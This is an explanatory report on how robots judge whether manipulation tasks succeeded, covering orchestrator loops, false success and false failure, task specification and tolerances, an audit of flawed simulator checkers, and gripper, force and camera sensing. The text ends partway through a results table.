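# Success detection in robots: deciding whether to finish, retry or stop

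## What success detection is and what a robot decides with it

Success detection is the judgment of whether a robot has carried out a manipulation task correctly. Robots need it because they can finish a movement without achieving its goal. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) demonstrates a Google DeepMind model on the task "put the blue pen into the black pen holder". The movement ends when the gripper opens above the holder and the arm draws back, but the robot has achieved the goal only if the pen is now standing in the holder. The pen may instead have caught on the rim, fallen behind the holder or stuck to a fingertip, and the arm would have moved in much the same way in each case.

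Answering the question requires evidence about the pen itself. The model in the demonstration combines several camera views. Most modern robots have more than one camera, typically one overhead and one on the wrist, and an object hidden from one may be visible to the other.

In this report, an attempt is one execution of a task, or of a single step of it, from start to end. A success detector is any rule, sensor test or model used to judge whether an attempt met its goal. Its output, the verdict, may be either a yes-or-no answer or a probability of success.

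### The control loop

A learned program called the policy turns what the robot senses into arm movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output movements. VLAs handle short commands well but struggle with long tasks, partly because developers train them mainly on short recordings (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*).

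Developers therefore often place an orchestrator above the policy. This higher-level model splits a task into steps, calls a policy for each step and decides when to start the next one. It is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video with text and answers in text. A VLM cannot move an arm by itself, so it sends written commands to the policy.

Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) sets out this division of labour. The orchestrator breaks up the task and "performs success detection to decide when to switch to the next step". Asked to pack a suitcase for a trip to London, it consults the travel itinerary and a weather forecast, chooses suitable clothes and sends the VLA a command such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA divides that command into movements of a few seconds each, beginning with taking the jacket from the wardrobe.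 The whole sequence runs as follows:

1. A person gives the robot an instruction.
2. The orchestrator receives camera images of the scene and issues a command for one step.
3. The policy attempts the step, taking in fresh images and sending out movements as it goes.
4. The success detector examines the evidence and returns a verdict.
5. The orchestrator finishes the task, issues the next command, retries the step, stops, or asks a person for help.

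Hu and colleagues write this as two nested loops. In the outer loop, the orchestrator produces a command *l*. In the inner loop, the policy uses the current observation *o* and the command *l* to pick an action, the robot executes it, and the program tests a termination condition β(*o*, *t*), where *t* is the time step. The command stays fixed until β becomes true, at which point control returns to the orchestrator.

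A success detector is one way to implement β. Alternatively, a fixed timer can hand back control every few seconds, or the orchestrator can predict in advance how long each command will take. Hu and colleagues compared all three on a simulated two-armed robot, with 200 trials on each of five tasks per category. On long tasks, the robot succeeded 57.4% of the time with the detector, 52.4% with an eight-second timer and 43.5% with predicted durations. On tasks with indirect instructions ("put the sourest fruit in the bowl"), the detector's lead over the timer was larger, 80.9% against 72.6%. The detector did not help on short tasks, probably because they require little switching between commands. These results somewhat overstate the detector's advantage, since the researchers gave it exact information from the simulator, which no physical robot has.

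On a physical robot, the evidence is less complete. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) describes a system in which the policy runs for 300 control steps by default. The orchestrator then receives an outside camera view, a view from the gripper and a short text. The text gives the arm's pose and the gripper's opening, and reports facts such as whether the gripper is empty or the step budget has run out. Much of the text's information comes from proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints, speeds and motor effort. Proprioception can show that the gripper is empty, but not where a dropped object went.

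The policy may also report on its own work. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, distinguishes even a detailed report of this kind from an independent success condition, which states what should be true of the world after the step succeeds. Some systems do not clearly separate the two. In one *Gemini Robotics 1.5* demonstration, a humanoid's VLA switched from picking up a tennis ball to putting it in a bag once the hand had grasped the ball, without a separate detector.

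The robot uses the verdict to decide what to do next. If the last step succeeded, the task ends, and if an earlier step succeeded, the robot moves on to the next command. If a step failed, the orchestrator can retry it without restarting the whole task, an ability that Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, claim for Google DeepMind's newer orchestrator. A detector may also be allowed to answer "uncertain", as in the prompt that Hu and colleagues used. When the answer is uncertain, the robot might look again or ask a person for help. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether an orchestrator requests human intervention when uncertain.

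The success verdict does not by itself determine what the robot does next, however. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026), the orchestrator marks an uncompleted step as failed and moves on to the next one, so better detection alone would not make that robot retry.

### False success and false failure

A false success is a verdict of success on an attempt that failed. *FailBench* (2026), a benchmark of VLMs as judges of robot tasks, contains a recording in which the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The apple appears in no later frame, yet the model's verification step describes it as clearly visible inside the bowl. An orchestrator that receives this false success goes on to the next step. If that step is to carry the bowl to the table, the robot brings an empty bowl, and its plan has no step for going back to get the apple.

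A false failure is a verdict of failure on an attempt that succeeded. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated benchmark in which the robot has to pick up two bottles, one with each arm. The robot does so, but the benchmark records a failure because its checker, a hand-written success detector that reads the simulator's exact state, also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table. The instruction never mentions this requirement. In a working robot, the same verdict would trigger a retry of a finished job, which would waste time and might knock over what the first attempt had put in place.

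Papers use different terms for the two errors. Song and colleagues call them phantom success and silent failure, while others call them false positives and false negatives. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) uses "silent" in the opposite sense, for failed attempts labeled as successes.

Hu and colleagues tested which error does more damage inside the loop by corrupting their detector's verdicts in one direction at a time, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, neither error hurt performance. At higher rates, false successes cut it drastically, probably because the orchestrator treated the command as completed and moved on. False failures did only moderate harm, but the researchers caution against relying on that result. They corrupted each check independently, so a wrong "no" had a good chance of being followed soon by a correct "yes". A real detector that misses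 a pen in one check will probably miss it a second later too, and the policy may then keep working on a finished step for a long time.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* sorts its system's failures on long tasks by cause, which gives a rough idea of how much detection errors matter compared with other faults. It counts a detection failure when the system ends a step too early, which amounts to a false success during the attempt, or too late, which amounts to a false failure. Detection accounted for 4 percentage points of a total failure rate of 22%, compared with 9 each for bad plans and for actions the VLA could not complete. With a general-purpose VLM as orchestrator, detection accounted for 6 points of a 44.5% failure rate. It was the smallest category both times, but these counts leave out wrong verdicts that did not cause a task to fail.

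### From plan monitors to learned detectors

Success detection has been a problem since the first robots that carried out their own plans. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, Munson (1971) argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must be able to monitor whether its execution succeeds. By then, the Stanford Research Institute had a program called STRIPS that planned actions for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms, and another called PLANEX that supervised their execution. As Fikes (1971) describes in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, PLANEX kept, for each point in the plan, the minimal set of statements that had to be true for the rest of the plan to work. Before every action it tested these sets, starting from the end of the plan. If the final set held, the task was complete. If an earlier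 set held, the robot executed the action that followed it, which could mean skipping or repeating a step. If none held, PLANEX called for a new plan. In Fikes's example, a robot that has to push three boxes together finds that two already touch and skips that push, then finds a door closed and plans a route through two other doors.

PLANEX tested statements in the robot's internal model of the world, so the accuracy of its verdicts depended on the sensing behind that model. Later work sometimes left sensing out. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, describes a monitor that assumes new information already arrives as logical statements. For decades engineers got from sensor data to a verdict with checks built for a single task or setting. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, note that this works in games and simple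 control problems but that most real tasks are hard to define in code. They also note that detectors trained on human labels tended to be accurate only for the tasks and conditions in their training data. Their method, SuccessVQA, adapts one pretrained VLM to very different settings by posing success as a question about a video. General learned detectors of this kind have since become more common.

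### Four sources of judgment

Hand-written checks and learned detectors now coexist with several other methods. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 works and sorts them into four families by who or what supplies the judgment. It uses the term "verifier", which is broader than "success detector" and covers anything that takes a context and a candidate behaviour and returns a score, including safety filters and programs that rate training data. The pen task shows how the four families differ.

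| Source of judgment | How it would judge the pen | What a verdict costs | What its credibility rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Someone looks at the holder | Human effort, so verdicts are few | Direct knowledge of what the task is for, though people can be inconsistent |
| Written rules | A program tests whether the pen's position lies inside the holder | Little, once the position is known | The match between the rule, the measured position and the task |
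| Trained models | A VLM receives the images and answers yes or no | Little, and the program can ask repeatedly | Accuracy on robots and scenes unlike the training data |
| The policy's own signals | A program reads how uncertain the policy was about its movements | Least of all, since the policy already computes the signal | An indirect link between the policy's state and the pen |

Wan and colleagues compare the four families on two properties. Availability covers how many resources a verdict takes, how early in the attempt it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much we can learn about the task from a high score. They find that credibility falls as availability rises across the four families.

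A person who inspects the pen holder afterwards judges the outcome itself, but only once the attempt is over, and the check requires someone's attention. A signal from inside the policy is available throughout the attempt. SAFE, one method in the survey, trains a small predictor on a VLA's internal representations and raises an alarm while the arm is still moving. However, such a signal measures whether the policy's behaviour looks reliable or familiar. A policy that habitually releases the pen slightly too early could assign high confidence to its movements even as the pen drops beside the holder.

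The authors argue for this broad pattern from how each family works, but did not test it by running all four on the same attempts. Written rules fit the pattern least well. In a simulator the exact position of every object is known, so a rule's verdicts take little computation, are repeatable and seem authoritative. Even so, Song and colleagues examined the checkers of 142 simulated tasks and confirmed defects in 49 of them. On a physical robot the rule also needs cameras or other sensors to estimate where the pen is, and any error in the estimate carries over into the verdict.

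How reliable a verdict must be depends on its use. Researchers also use verdicts to train and rank policies, and Wan and colleagues argue that a moderate error rate can average out when verdicts only select among recorded attempts. A verdict that decides whether a moving robot may continue has to arrive within milliseconds, and a single wrong one can damage the hardware. Human judgment is too slow and costly for that role. In the surveyed work, researchers use it mostly to produce a small set of labels for checking cheaper sources of verdicts.

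## Writing down what counts as success

Before engineers can build or test a success detector, they have to write down what counts as success. An instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster" doesn't specify how far off-centre the mug may be, whether the gripper must have let go, or how long the mug must stay there. People fill in such details without noticing, but engineers have to specify them in advance for a program. Even people who label recordings by hand need a rule for cases such as a mug that stands half over the coaster's edge.

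To turn an instruction into a test for success, the engineer chooses which physical quantities to measure, sets conditions on them, and decides how long the conditions must hold.

### Quantities, conditions and holding times

A success check usually has to measure more than an object's position. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark of 84 robot tasks. For the task of placing a white mug, the checker tests the mug's position, whether the mug touches the table and whether the gripper has let go of it. Other tasks need other measurements, such as how far a drawer has opened or how deep a part sits in its socket.

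A condition then compares each quantity with a target. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) puts this in a compact form. Let *s* be the current state of the scene and *g* a reference state in which the task is done. Each condition *m* has a distance *d*ₘ(*s*, *g*) and a tolerance εₘ, and the state counts as a success when

*d*ₘ(*s*, *g*) ≤ εₘ for every condition *m*.

If no condition covers a quantity, it can take any value. In one of the paper's tasks, a cube must be within 4 cm of a target position, but its rotation doesn't matter. Another goal for the same cube requires a specific rotation and allows any position.

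Benchmark developers often write such conditions in a logical language. *MESA* (2026) uses one called BDDL, which describes a task's starting state and goal as lists of logical statements about objects. In an example from *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), the goal is that the stove is on and the moka pot is on the burner. This reads almost like the instruction, but "on the burner" still needs a measurable definition. A function in the simulator's code has to set how much contact is required, and how much sideways offset is allowed, for one object to count as being on another.

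The choice of tolerance can decide which policy looks better. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited seven simulated benchmarks by hand and compared a VLA with three versions of it that compute their movements faster. In one task, scanning an object, an attempt counts as a success only if the sideways misalignment is within a set limit. With a limit of 25 mm, the original VLA succeeded in 31% of attempts and one of the faster versions in 36%. With a limit of 50 mm, the original succeeded in 58% and the same faster version in 50%. The task instruction doesn't state the limit, so neither ranking is more correct than the other.

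The last step is to specify how long the conditions must hold. *Vegetable Peeling* (2024) trains a robot hand to turn an object and then hold it firmly. An attempt succeeds when the object stays within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its goal orientation, with every fingertip touching it, for eight consecutive time steps. Without the time requirement, a policy could count as successful while swinging the object back and forth through the goal orientation. *Embodied Playground* (2026) requires books on a shelf to satisfy all placement rules for half a second, and a finished Tower of Hanoi to stay stable for one second.

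Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time requirement. A continuous hold restarts the clock after any violation, so the robot can try again. A fixed window requires the condition to be true throughout a set interval, so a violation is final.

Many evaluations don't require the goal to be held for any length of time. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* follows what it describes as the standard convention, which counts an attempt as successful if any state along the way meets the goal. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) counts only the final step, so picking up an object and then dropping it is a failure, whereas the first rule would count it as a success. The final-step rule can still count a false success if an object is passing through the right place just as time runs out.

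These differences matter because policies often reach a goal and then lose it. In *HandsOn*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested policies that control robot hands on 66 simulated tasks. One kind of task requires setting two knobs so that both are at their target settings at the same time. Failures were concentrated in a few areas, including tasks where both hands had to hold their targets together and tasks where the robot had to maintain a goal it had already reached. A checker that accepted the first matching state would have counted some of those failed attempts as successes.

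### End states and behaviours

Some goals specify a final state, such as a peg seated in a hole, which anyone can check by inspecting the peg afterwards. Other goals specify an action, such as shaking a bottle. A picture taken at the end can't show whether the robot shook the bottle or only lifted it.

*OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores household plans with four kinds of condition. An "at end" condition must be true when the plan finishes, an "always" condition throughout, and a "sometime" condition at least once. An ordering condition requires one state to occur no later than another. In one task, the robot has to take a T-shirt from a bed, wash it and put it back on the bed. The end condition, that the T-shirt is on the bed, is already true before the robot moves. Only the "sometime" condition checks for washing, by requiring the T-shirt to be in the washer while the washer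 is running.

*ManipScope* (2026) includes a task in which the robot lifts a pot onto a pad. The evaluation program records whether the pot ever rose more than 6 cm, so a robot that slides the pot across the table does not pass. In other tasks, the robot has to place an object and then press a bell while the object is still in place.

Formal languages exist for conditions of this kind. Wan and colleagues explain that an ordinary goal condition checks one state and returns yes or no, whereas a temporal-logic specification covers the whole attempt and can return a margin. For example, if the gripper must close within 0.25 m of the table, closing at 0.10 m satisfies the rule with 0.15 m to spare, and closing at 0.30 m violates it by 0.05 m. Researchers also use such languages for safety conditions that they test separately from the goal, as Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *ManiGuard*.

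Some instructions don't make clear whether they concern the result or the method. Chen and colleagues examined a task in which a robot was told to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. In one attempt, the robot knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it, the bottle rolled into the bin's region, and the checker recorded a success. The researchers then required the gripper to have been directly above that region in the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered it. Under this rule, the original VLA's success rate stayed at 24%, while that of one faster version fell from 28% to 22%.

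Someone who only wanted a clear table might have accepted the rolling bottle. Yang and colleagues do not compare an attempt with a reference sequence of movements, so different strategies can succeed. They impose an order only when the goal requires one, which seems the right default. A condition on the method belongs in the specification when the instruction asks for that method, or when the result cannot be recognised without it.

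### How SimAudit tests a checker

Developers usually test a checker by running a scripted expert, a program that completes the task as they intended, and confirming that the checker accepts the result. This leaves most possible outcomes untested. A learned policy may stop halfway or finish the task in a way the developers did not foresee. The audit of 142 tasks by Song and colleagues, mentioned earlier, searched for such cases automatically. Its pipeline, SimAudit (November 2026), uses a large language model (LLM) agent that can read code and write programs. The tasks come from three simulated benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo.

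The four stages are easiest to follow on one task, in which the robot places an object, here a computer mouse, on a stand.

1. **Read.** The agent describes what must be true for the task to count as done, using only the instruction. It then describes what the checker accepts, using only the code. Keeping the two apart prevents the code from colouring the agent's reading of the task. Here the instruction requires the mouse to be on the stand. The checker requires the mouse to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the last command to each gripper to be "open". It tests neither height nor contact.
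2. **Guess.** The agent proposes up to four states in which the checker and a person would disagree, and names the line of code responsible. One guess is that the robot holds the mouse above the stand and never sets it down.
3. **Stage.** The agent writes a short program that creates the state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions under simulated physics where possible. The robot grasps the mouse, lifts it over the stand and receives the command to open its gripper. On the next physics step the checker returns success. That ends the episode, although the fingers are still closed around the mouse and the stand is 21 cm below it.
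4. **Review.** A separate VLM receives the instruction, rendered views from several cameras and the checker's verdicts, but never the code. It judges whether the pictures show a real disagreement.

The review stage guards against the agent's own mistakes. A staging program might leave an object below the tabletop or create a state that no robot could reach. The researchers counted a defect only if the pictures clearly showed the disagreement and the state was reachable. A state was reachable if objects could move into it under physics or if a released object could come to rest in it, which excluded objects floating in mid-air.

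The agent proposed 568 states, four for each task. In 183 of them, the checker returned the verdict the agent had predicted. About two-thirds of those failed review, and merging duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks. Of the defects, 40 were false successes and 21 were false failures. On average, auditing a task took 18 minutes and cost $0.78 in model calls.

Two human annotators independently confirmed all 61 defects. They also examined 50 randomly chosen candidates that the review had rejected and found no real defects among them. The defects that SimAudit reports are therefore very likely genuine. Neither check covers flaws that the agent never guessed, so the number of defects it misses is unknown. The agent made at most four guesses per task, so 61 is best read as a minimum.

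### Five causes of wrong verdicts

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause. A checker can measure the wrong thing, test the wrong conditions or decide too early. These causes correspond to the three steps of writing a condition.

| Cause | Example | Defects | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A bottle counts as shaken once the robot has lifted it 3 cm | 17 | False success |
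| Unstated requirement | A digit 8 fails because it is turned by half a circle, though it looks the same | 15 | False failure |
| Proxy signal | A mouse counts as placed because the gripper has received the command to open | 16 | Either (10 false successes, 6 false failures) |
| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside the cup | 10 | False success |
| Transient success | A stack of blocks counts as built while it is toppling | 3 | False success |

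A checker with missing conditions tests less than the instruction requires, while one with unstated requirements tests more. Unstated requirements often come from the expert demonstrations. Chen and colleagues found a task in which the robot has to place a shoe on a mat, and the checker rejects the shoe unless its toe points in the direction used in every demonstration, even though the instruction doesn't specify one.

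A proxy signal is a quantity used in place of the one that matters. RoboTwin's checkers treat a gripper as open if its last command was above 0.8, on a scale where higher means more open, and as closed if the command was below 0.2. The command arrives before the fingers move, so a checker can count the gripper as open too early, which explains the mouse in mid-air. Relying on the command also causes false failures. In one task, the cup is on its coaster and the arm has withdrawn, but the checker keeps returning failure because the policy's last command was 0.7.

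In ten RoboTwin defects, the checker recorded success while the robot still held the object, and eight of these came from the gripper command. When the researchers let the ten cases continue with the gripper commanded open, all ten objects ended up in the right place. The checker was therefore only early if the policy would have gone on to release the object, but it counted an unfinished task as a success if the policy would have stopped there. The recorded episode is identical in both cases.

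Many of RoboCasa365's success checkers call the same few helper functions, which test only contact and horizontal distance. When a helper's test is too loose, every task that uses it can count failures as successes. For example, fruit beside an overturned colander counts as in the colander, and a mug standing upside down under a coffee machine's spout counts as ready for coffee.

The toppling stack has three blocks. Each overhangs the one below by an amount that the checker allows for a pair, but the overhangs add up. The checker returns success at the first matching step, which ends the episode, and the stack is falling within 60 milliseconds.

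The benchmarks differ in the direction of their errors, so simulated success rates are not always inflated. RoboCasa365 had 17 false successes and 1 false failure, and RoboTwin 2.0 had 20 and 11, but RoboDojo had 3 false successes and 9 false failures.

### Repairing the checkers and rescoring policies

The researchers repaired the checkers' measurements first, because the rest of the verdict depends on them. A repaired checker treats an object as held when the gripper's links exert force on it and as released when they do not, regardless of the last command. The researchers then matched the conditions to the instruction, adding any that were missing and deleting any that the instruction did not mention. Finally, they required all the repaired conditions to hold for one second before the checker returns success.

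A repair can make a task harder than the instruction requires, so the researchers reran the scripted experts, and the repaired checkers accepted 1,233 expert episodes. They also kept the states that had exposed the 61 defects as a permanent test set, to confirm that each repair fixed its defect.

They then scored attempts by released policies with both versions of each checker. The policies kept running after the original checker returned success, so a robot that let go of an object a moment later could still pass the revised one. On RoboTwin 2.0, where five policies ran all 50 tasks, between 3.1% and 5.6% of each policy's verdicts changed. The largest change was 9.1%, or about 10 of 110 attempts, for a policy called VPP on RoboDojo. Those attempts covered 11 tasks already known to have defects, so the share across the whole benchmark would probably be lower.

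The effect varied more across policies and tasks than the averages suggest. In RoboTwin's bell task, the simulator reports contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm, and the original checker accepts this as a press. Under the repaired checker, the success rate of the policy X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, and that of another policy, π0.5, fell to zero. A third, LingBot-VA, kept all its successes because it actually pressed the bell. In a task that involves moving a stapler onto a pad, the original checker was too strict and rejected staplers turned by a few degrees. The policy Evo-1 had no successes under that checker but succeeded in most attempts under the repaired one.

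The rescoring also supports the one-second rule more strongly than the audit does. Transient success accounted for only three of the 61 defects, but for 50 of the 175 false successes that the repairs removed in the RoboTwin attempts, second only to presses without contact. In a typical case, a phone tipped over within a second of being placed on its stand. Defects that are rare in code can be common in practice if policies often reach the states that trigger them.

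Despite this, the policies' rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks, though only narrowly on RoboDojo. There, VPP went from 5.5 percentage points behind the leader to 0.9, a gap of roughly one attempt.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that corrections can reverse rankings. After they repaired the shoe task, the original VLA went from three points behind a faster version to five points ahead. The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues mostly compared different policies on averages over many tasks, while Chen and colleagues compared close variants of one policy on single tasks, where a few verdicts can change the order. The gap between best and worst in Song and colleagues' comparison on RoboTwin was almost 50 points. Some of the reversals Chen and colleagues found are also slight. In one group of tasks, the policies had been receiving outdated instructions.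 Fixing this raised the original VLA from 0.4% to 53.2% and from last place to first, but all three faster versions also rose to at least 52.2%.

A developer can therefore probably use imperfect checkers to choose between very different policies, but not to tell whether a small change helped or whether a robot can do one particular job. Imperfect checkers are also inadequate for a robot that acts on each verdict as it comes.

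### A worked specification

Luo and colleagues write a task card for every task in their benchmark. The card specifies the goal, the standard starting and final states, the allowed and forbidden actions, the known shortcuts and the time limit. It also lists evidence of completion that does not depend on the checker's output, such as object positions or images. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) similarly specifies the initial conditions, goal and process constraints for each of its 16 household tasks.

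The table below applies this approach to the instruction "put the mug on the coaster". The mug starts upright on a table, among other objects. The coaster is 10 cm across and the mug's base is 7 cm. The numbers are illustrative and would differ in another kitchen.

| Part | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The mug's base touches the coaster | A mug hovering above it |
| Goal | No part of the gripper exerts force on the mug | A mug that the robot is still holding |
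| Tolerance | The centre of the base is within 1.5 cm of the coaster's centre | A mug that overhangs the edge |
| Tolerance | The mug is within 5 degrees of upright | A mug that is upside down, on its side or leaning on something |
| Holding time | All of the above are true together for one second without a break | A mug that is sliding or tipping |
| Must not have happened | The mug fell to the floor at any point | A mug dropped, picked up and then placed |
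| Must not have happened | Another object moved more than 5 cm from where it started | A glass pushed across the table to make room |
| Time limit | The holding time ends within 60 seconds of the start | An attempt that never finishes |

The position tolerance follows from the sizes of the coaster and the mug. The coaster has a radius of 5 cm and the mug's base has a radius of 3.5 cm, so the whole base rests on the coaster only if their centres are at most 1.5 cm apart. The tolerance could be larger if a slight overhang is acceptable. The limit on other objects is the one *ManipScope* uses for its reference objects.

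The two conditions about what must not happen have to be monitored throughout the attempt, because a final picture would show neither the fall nor the glass's original position. They also go beyond the literal instruction. Most people would take them for granted, but an engineer who adds them should state them explicitly to avoid hidden requirements like those SimAudit found.

By design, the specification does not restrict which way the handle points, which arm the robot uses, or whether it lifts or slides the mug. A checker copied from demonstrations might well have restricted all three.

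The specification then needs testing on more than a single successful example. Luo and colleagues test each new task on at least 20 attempts by human operators, covering successes, failures, time-outs and borderline states. They accept the task only if the labels agree with the independent evidence at least 98% of the time. For the mug task, useful test cases would include a mug placed correctly with its handle pointing backwards, one held just above the coaster with the gripper commanded open, one 1.4 cm off-centre, one 1.6 cm off-centre, and one that stands for half a second and then tips over.

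On a physical robot, a detector that uses camera images would have to infer whether the mug is touching the coaster, and the force between the gripper and the mug may not be visible at all.

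## Choosing sensors that can reveal the outcome

A detector cannot recover what the robot's sensors did not record. Suppose that in one attempt a mug rests on its coaster, and in another the gripper holds it 2 mm above the coaster. If the only sensor is a camera pointing straight down, the two images may be practically identical. A detector that receives the same input both times returns the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of the attempts. A larger model or more training data would not help. For each condition in the specification, the engineer has to find a measurement that differs depending on whether the condition is true.

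| Channel | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper opening | Something is between the fingers, and roughly how wide it is | Which object it is, or whether the grip will hold |
| Suction pressure | The cup has sealed against a surface | Whether the object has come free of whatever held it |
| Joint motion and motor effort | Where the arm went and whether it met a load | Where an object went after release |
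| Force and torque at the wrist or tool | How much resistance or weight there is | What causes the resistance |
| Touch sensors on the fingertips | Contact with a held object and its strength | Anything the fingers do not touch |
| Fixed camera | Where objects are relative to each other | Forces, and anything behind the arm or another object |
| Wrist camera | The area around the gripper from close up | The rest of the scene, and whatever a held object blocks |

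### Grippers and suction cups

The simplest test of a grasp uses the gripper's own position sensor. In *DISF* (2025), the robot lifts the object, commands the gripper to close further, waits one second and reads the gap between the fingers. Empty fingers close almost completely, so a gap of more than 3 mm counts as a successful grasp. The threshold determines which objects the test misses. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) used a threshold of 1 cm and often recorded false failures on thin objects.

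Motor current can help detect contact because it rises when the fingers meet something. The controller in *Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit* (2026) uses this rise to detect the fruit, then estimates its size from the jaw gap. It registered no false contacts in 1,500 simulated closings with an empty gripper. The mechanism determines whether current can also confirm that the object is still there. In the prosthetic hand in *Stable In-hand Manipulation for a Lightweight Four-motor Prosthetic Hand* (2026), current spikes at first contact, but the hand then keeps its position without a sustained high current, so current cannot be used to monitor the hold. *Hybrid Roller-Jamming Gripper for Object Acquisition and Retention Under Pose Uncertainty* (2026) describes a gripper with a roller on each finger. Its motor current indicates the overall closing load, but not whether both rollers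 touch the object or the grasp is stable.

Yu and colleagues therefore advise checking a grasp by how the object responds when the robot next moves. *AGM* (Gao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind. When the gripper closes on something, the program marks 36 points around it in the front camera's image and tracks them until the gripper has risen 3 cm. It then takes the one-third of visible points that rose furthest and accepts the grasp if their median rise is at least 4 pixels. An empty gripper also rises, but the surface below it does not move.

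The researchers compared this test with one that used only the gripper's load and the arm's height. In a simulated task of putting a set number of cubes in a bin, the robot succeeded in 84% of episodes with point tracking and 78% without. In a task of repeatedly placing a cube on a target, it succeeded in 100% and 98%. Each test had 50 episodes, so the differences are about three episodes in the first task and one in the second. For rigid cubes, the gripper and arm readings evidently provide most of the information a grasp check needs.

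A suction cup has no finger gap to measure, but its vacuum pressure shows whether it has a seal. A seal doesn't prove that a robot has picked an apple, because the cup can seal perfectly against one that is still attached to the tree. In *An analysis of sensor selection for fruit picking with suction-based grippers*, Krueger, Rosette and Davidson (2026) recorded 83 picking attempts in a commercial orchard, 11 of which failed. They measured vacuum pressure, bending around the cup, distance to the fruit and force at the wrist. From these signals, a classifier made of many small decision trees labeled each moment as picking, about to fail, picked or failed, with 91.3% accuracy.

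The most useful sensor changed during the pick. Bending and pressure sensors gave the best warning of a slip. Wrist force best confirmed that the stem had broken, because the gripper then carries the apple's full weight. On its own, however, wrist force predicted slips poorly. The researchers reserved only a tenth of the attempts for testing, so their figures for failures come from very few apples.

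### Force and torque curves

A camera cannot show how tight a screw is, so screwdriving robots usually judge tightness by whether the torque, or twisting force, has reached a threshold. The controller in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) turns the bolt at constant speed until the measured torque reaches a target.

A torque curve contains more information than its final value. *PyScrew* (2025), a collection of industrial screwdriving data, describes four phases: finding the hole, driving the screw in, pre-tightening and final tightening. In the last phase the driver slows to 40 revolutions per minute and aims for 1.4 newton metres, with an allowed range of 1.2 to 1.6. The program also aborts if the screw turns more than 2,000 degrees in total. The angle matters because a jammed screw can reach the target torque too early, while a screw in a stripped thread may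 turn without ever reaching it.

Sudden changes in the torque curve can reveal particular events. In an experiment in *Haptics of Screwing and Unscrewing for its Application in Smart Factories* (2018), torque dropped sharply each time the bit slipped in the screw's head. The torque climbed steeply once the head met the plastic. The prototype had no torque limit, so the robot kept turning and ruined the thread.

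A robot can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate force readings, because different causes can produce the same force. The robot in *Autonomous Industrial Assembly using Force, Torque, and RGB-D sensing* (2020) threads a nut onto a stud and stops when it measures enough torque. As the hand moved down with each turn, its fingertips sometimes pressed against the base plate, and the friction alone produced enough torque to meet the stopping rule. An assembly can also be faulty even when the final torque is correct. The screwdriving dataset *AURSAD* (2021) includes assemblies with an extra washer, and a screw could still reach its target torque in these.

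### Cameras and the drop test

Cameras give the most direct evidence of where an object ended up, provided nothing blocks the view. A fixed camera shows the whole scene, but the arm often covers the object at the key moment. A wrist camera gets closer, but a held object may fill its image. Images are also weak evidence of contact, which VLMs in particular judge poorly.

A scripted check can get around a blocked view by having the robot change the scene. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a grasping policy on more than 580,000 attempts by seven robots, too many for people to label. After each attempt, the arm moved out of view with whatever it was holding, and a camera over the robot's shoulder photographed the bin. The robot then opened its gripper over the bin, and the camera took a second picture. If the gripper had been empty, the two pictures would match, so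 the program subtracted one from the other and counted a difference above a threshold as a successful grasp. The 2016 project had already used a similar drop test to catch thin objects that its gripper reading missed.

The drop test can miss a successful grasp because a small object may change too few pixels. Kalashnikov and colleagues examined 28 failures recorded for their best policy and found that 3 were successes. They looked only at recorded failures, so they could not have found false successes. The test also undoes the grasp, which is acceptable when collecting training data but not when the robot needs the object for its next step.

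### How much joint data can recover

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, a June 2026 study by Aarav Bedi, tests whether the joint measurements that every robot arm already takes can expose false successes. In simulation, a two-armed robot passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. A script controlled the arms. Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction, so that some attempts failed for physical reasons.

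Bedi then kept 500 attempts per task that a simple check based on joint data had flagged as successful. According to the simulator's exact state, 238 of the cube attempts and 159 of the peg attempts had failed. Bedi trained one classifier to find these false successes from 39 statistics of joint velocity, and another to find them from the object's two image coordinates and its area in pixels in the final camera image. The results below come from 150 attempts per task that Bedi kept out of training.

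| Task | Evidence | False successes caught | True successes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Cube transfer | Camera image | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Peg insertion | Joint data | 64.6% | 81.4% |
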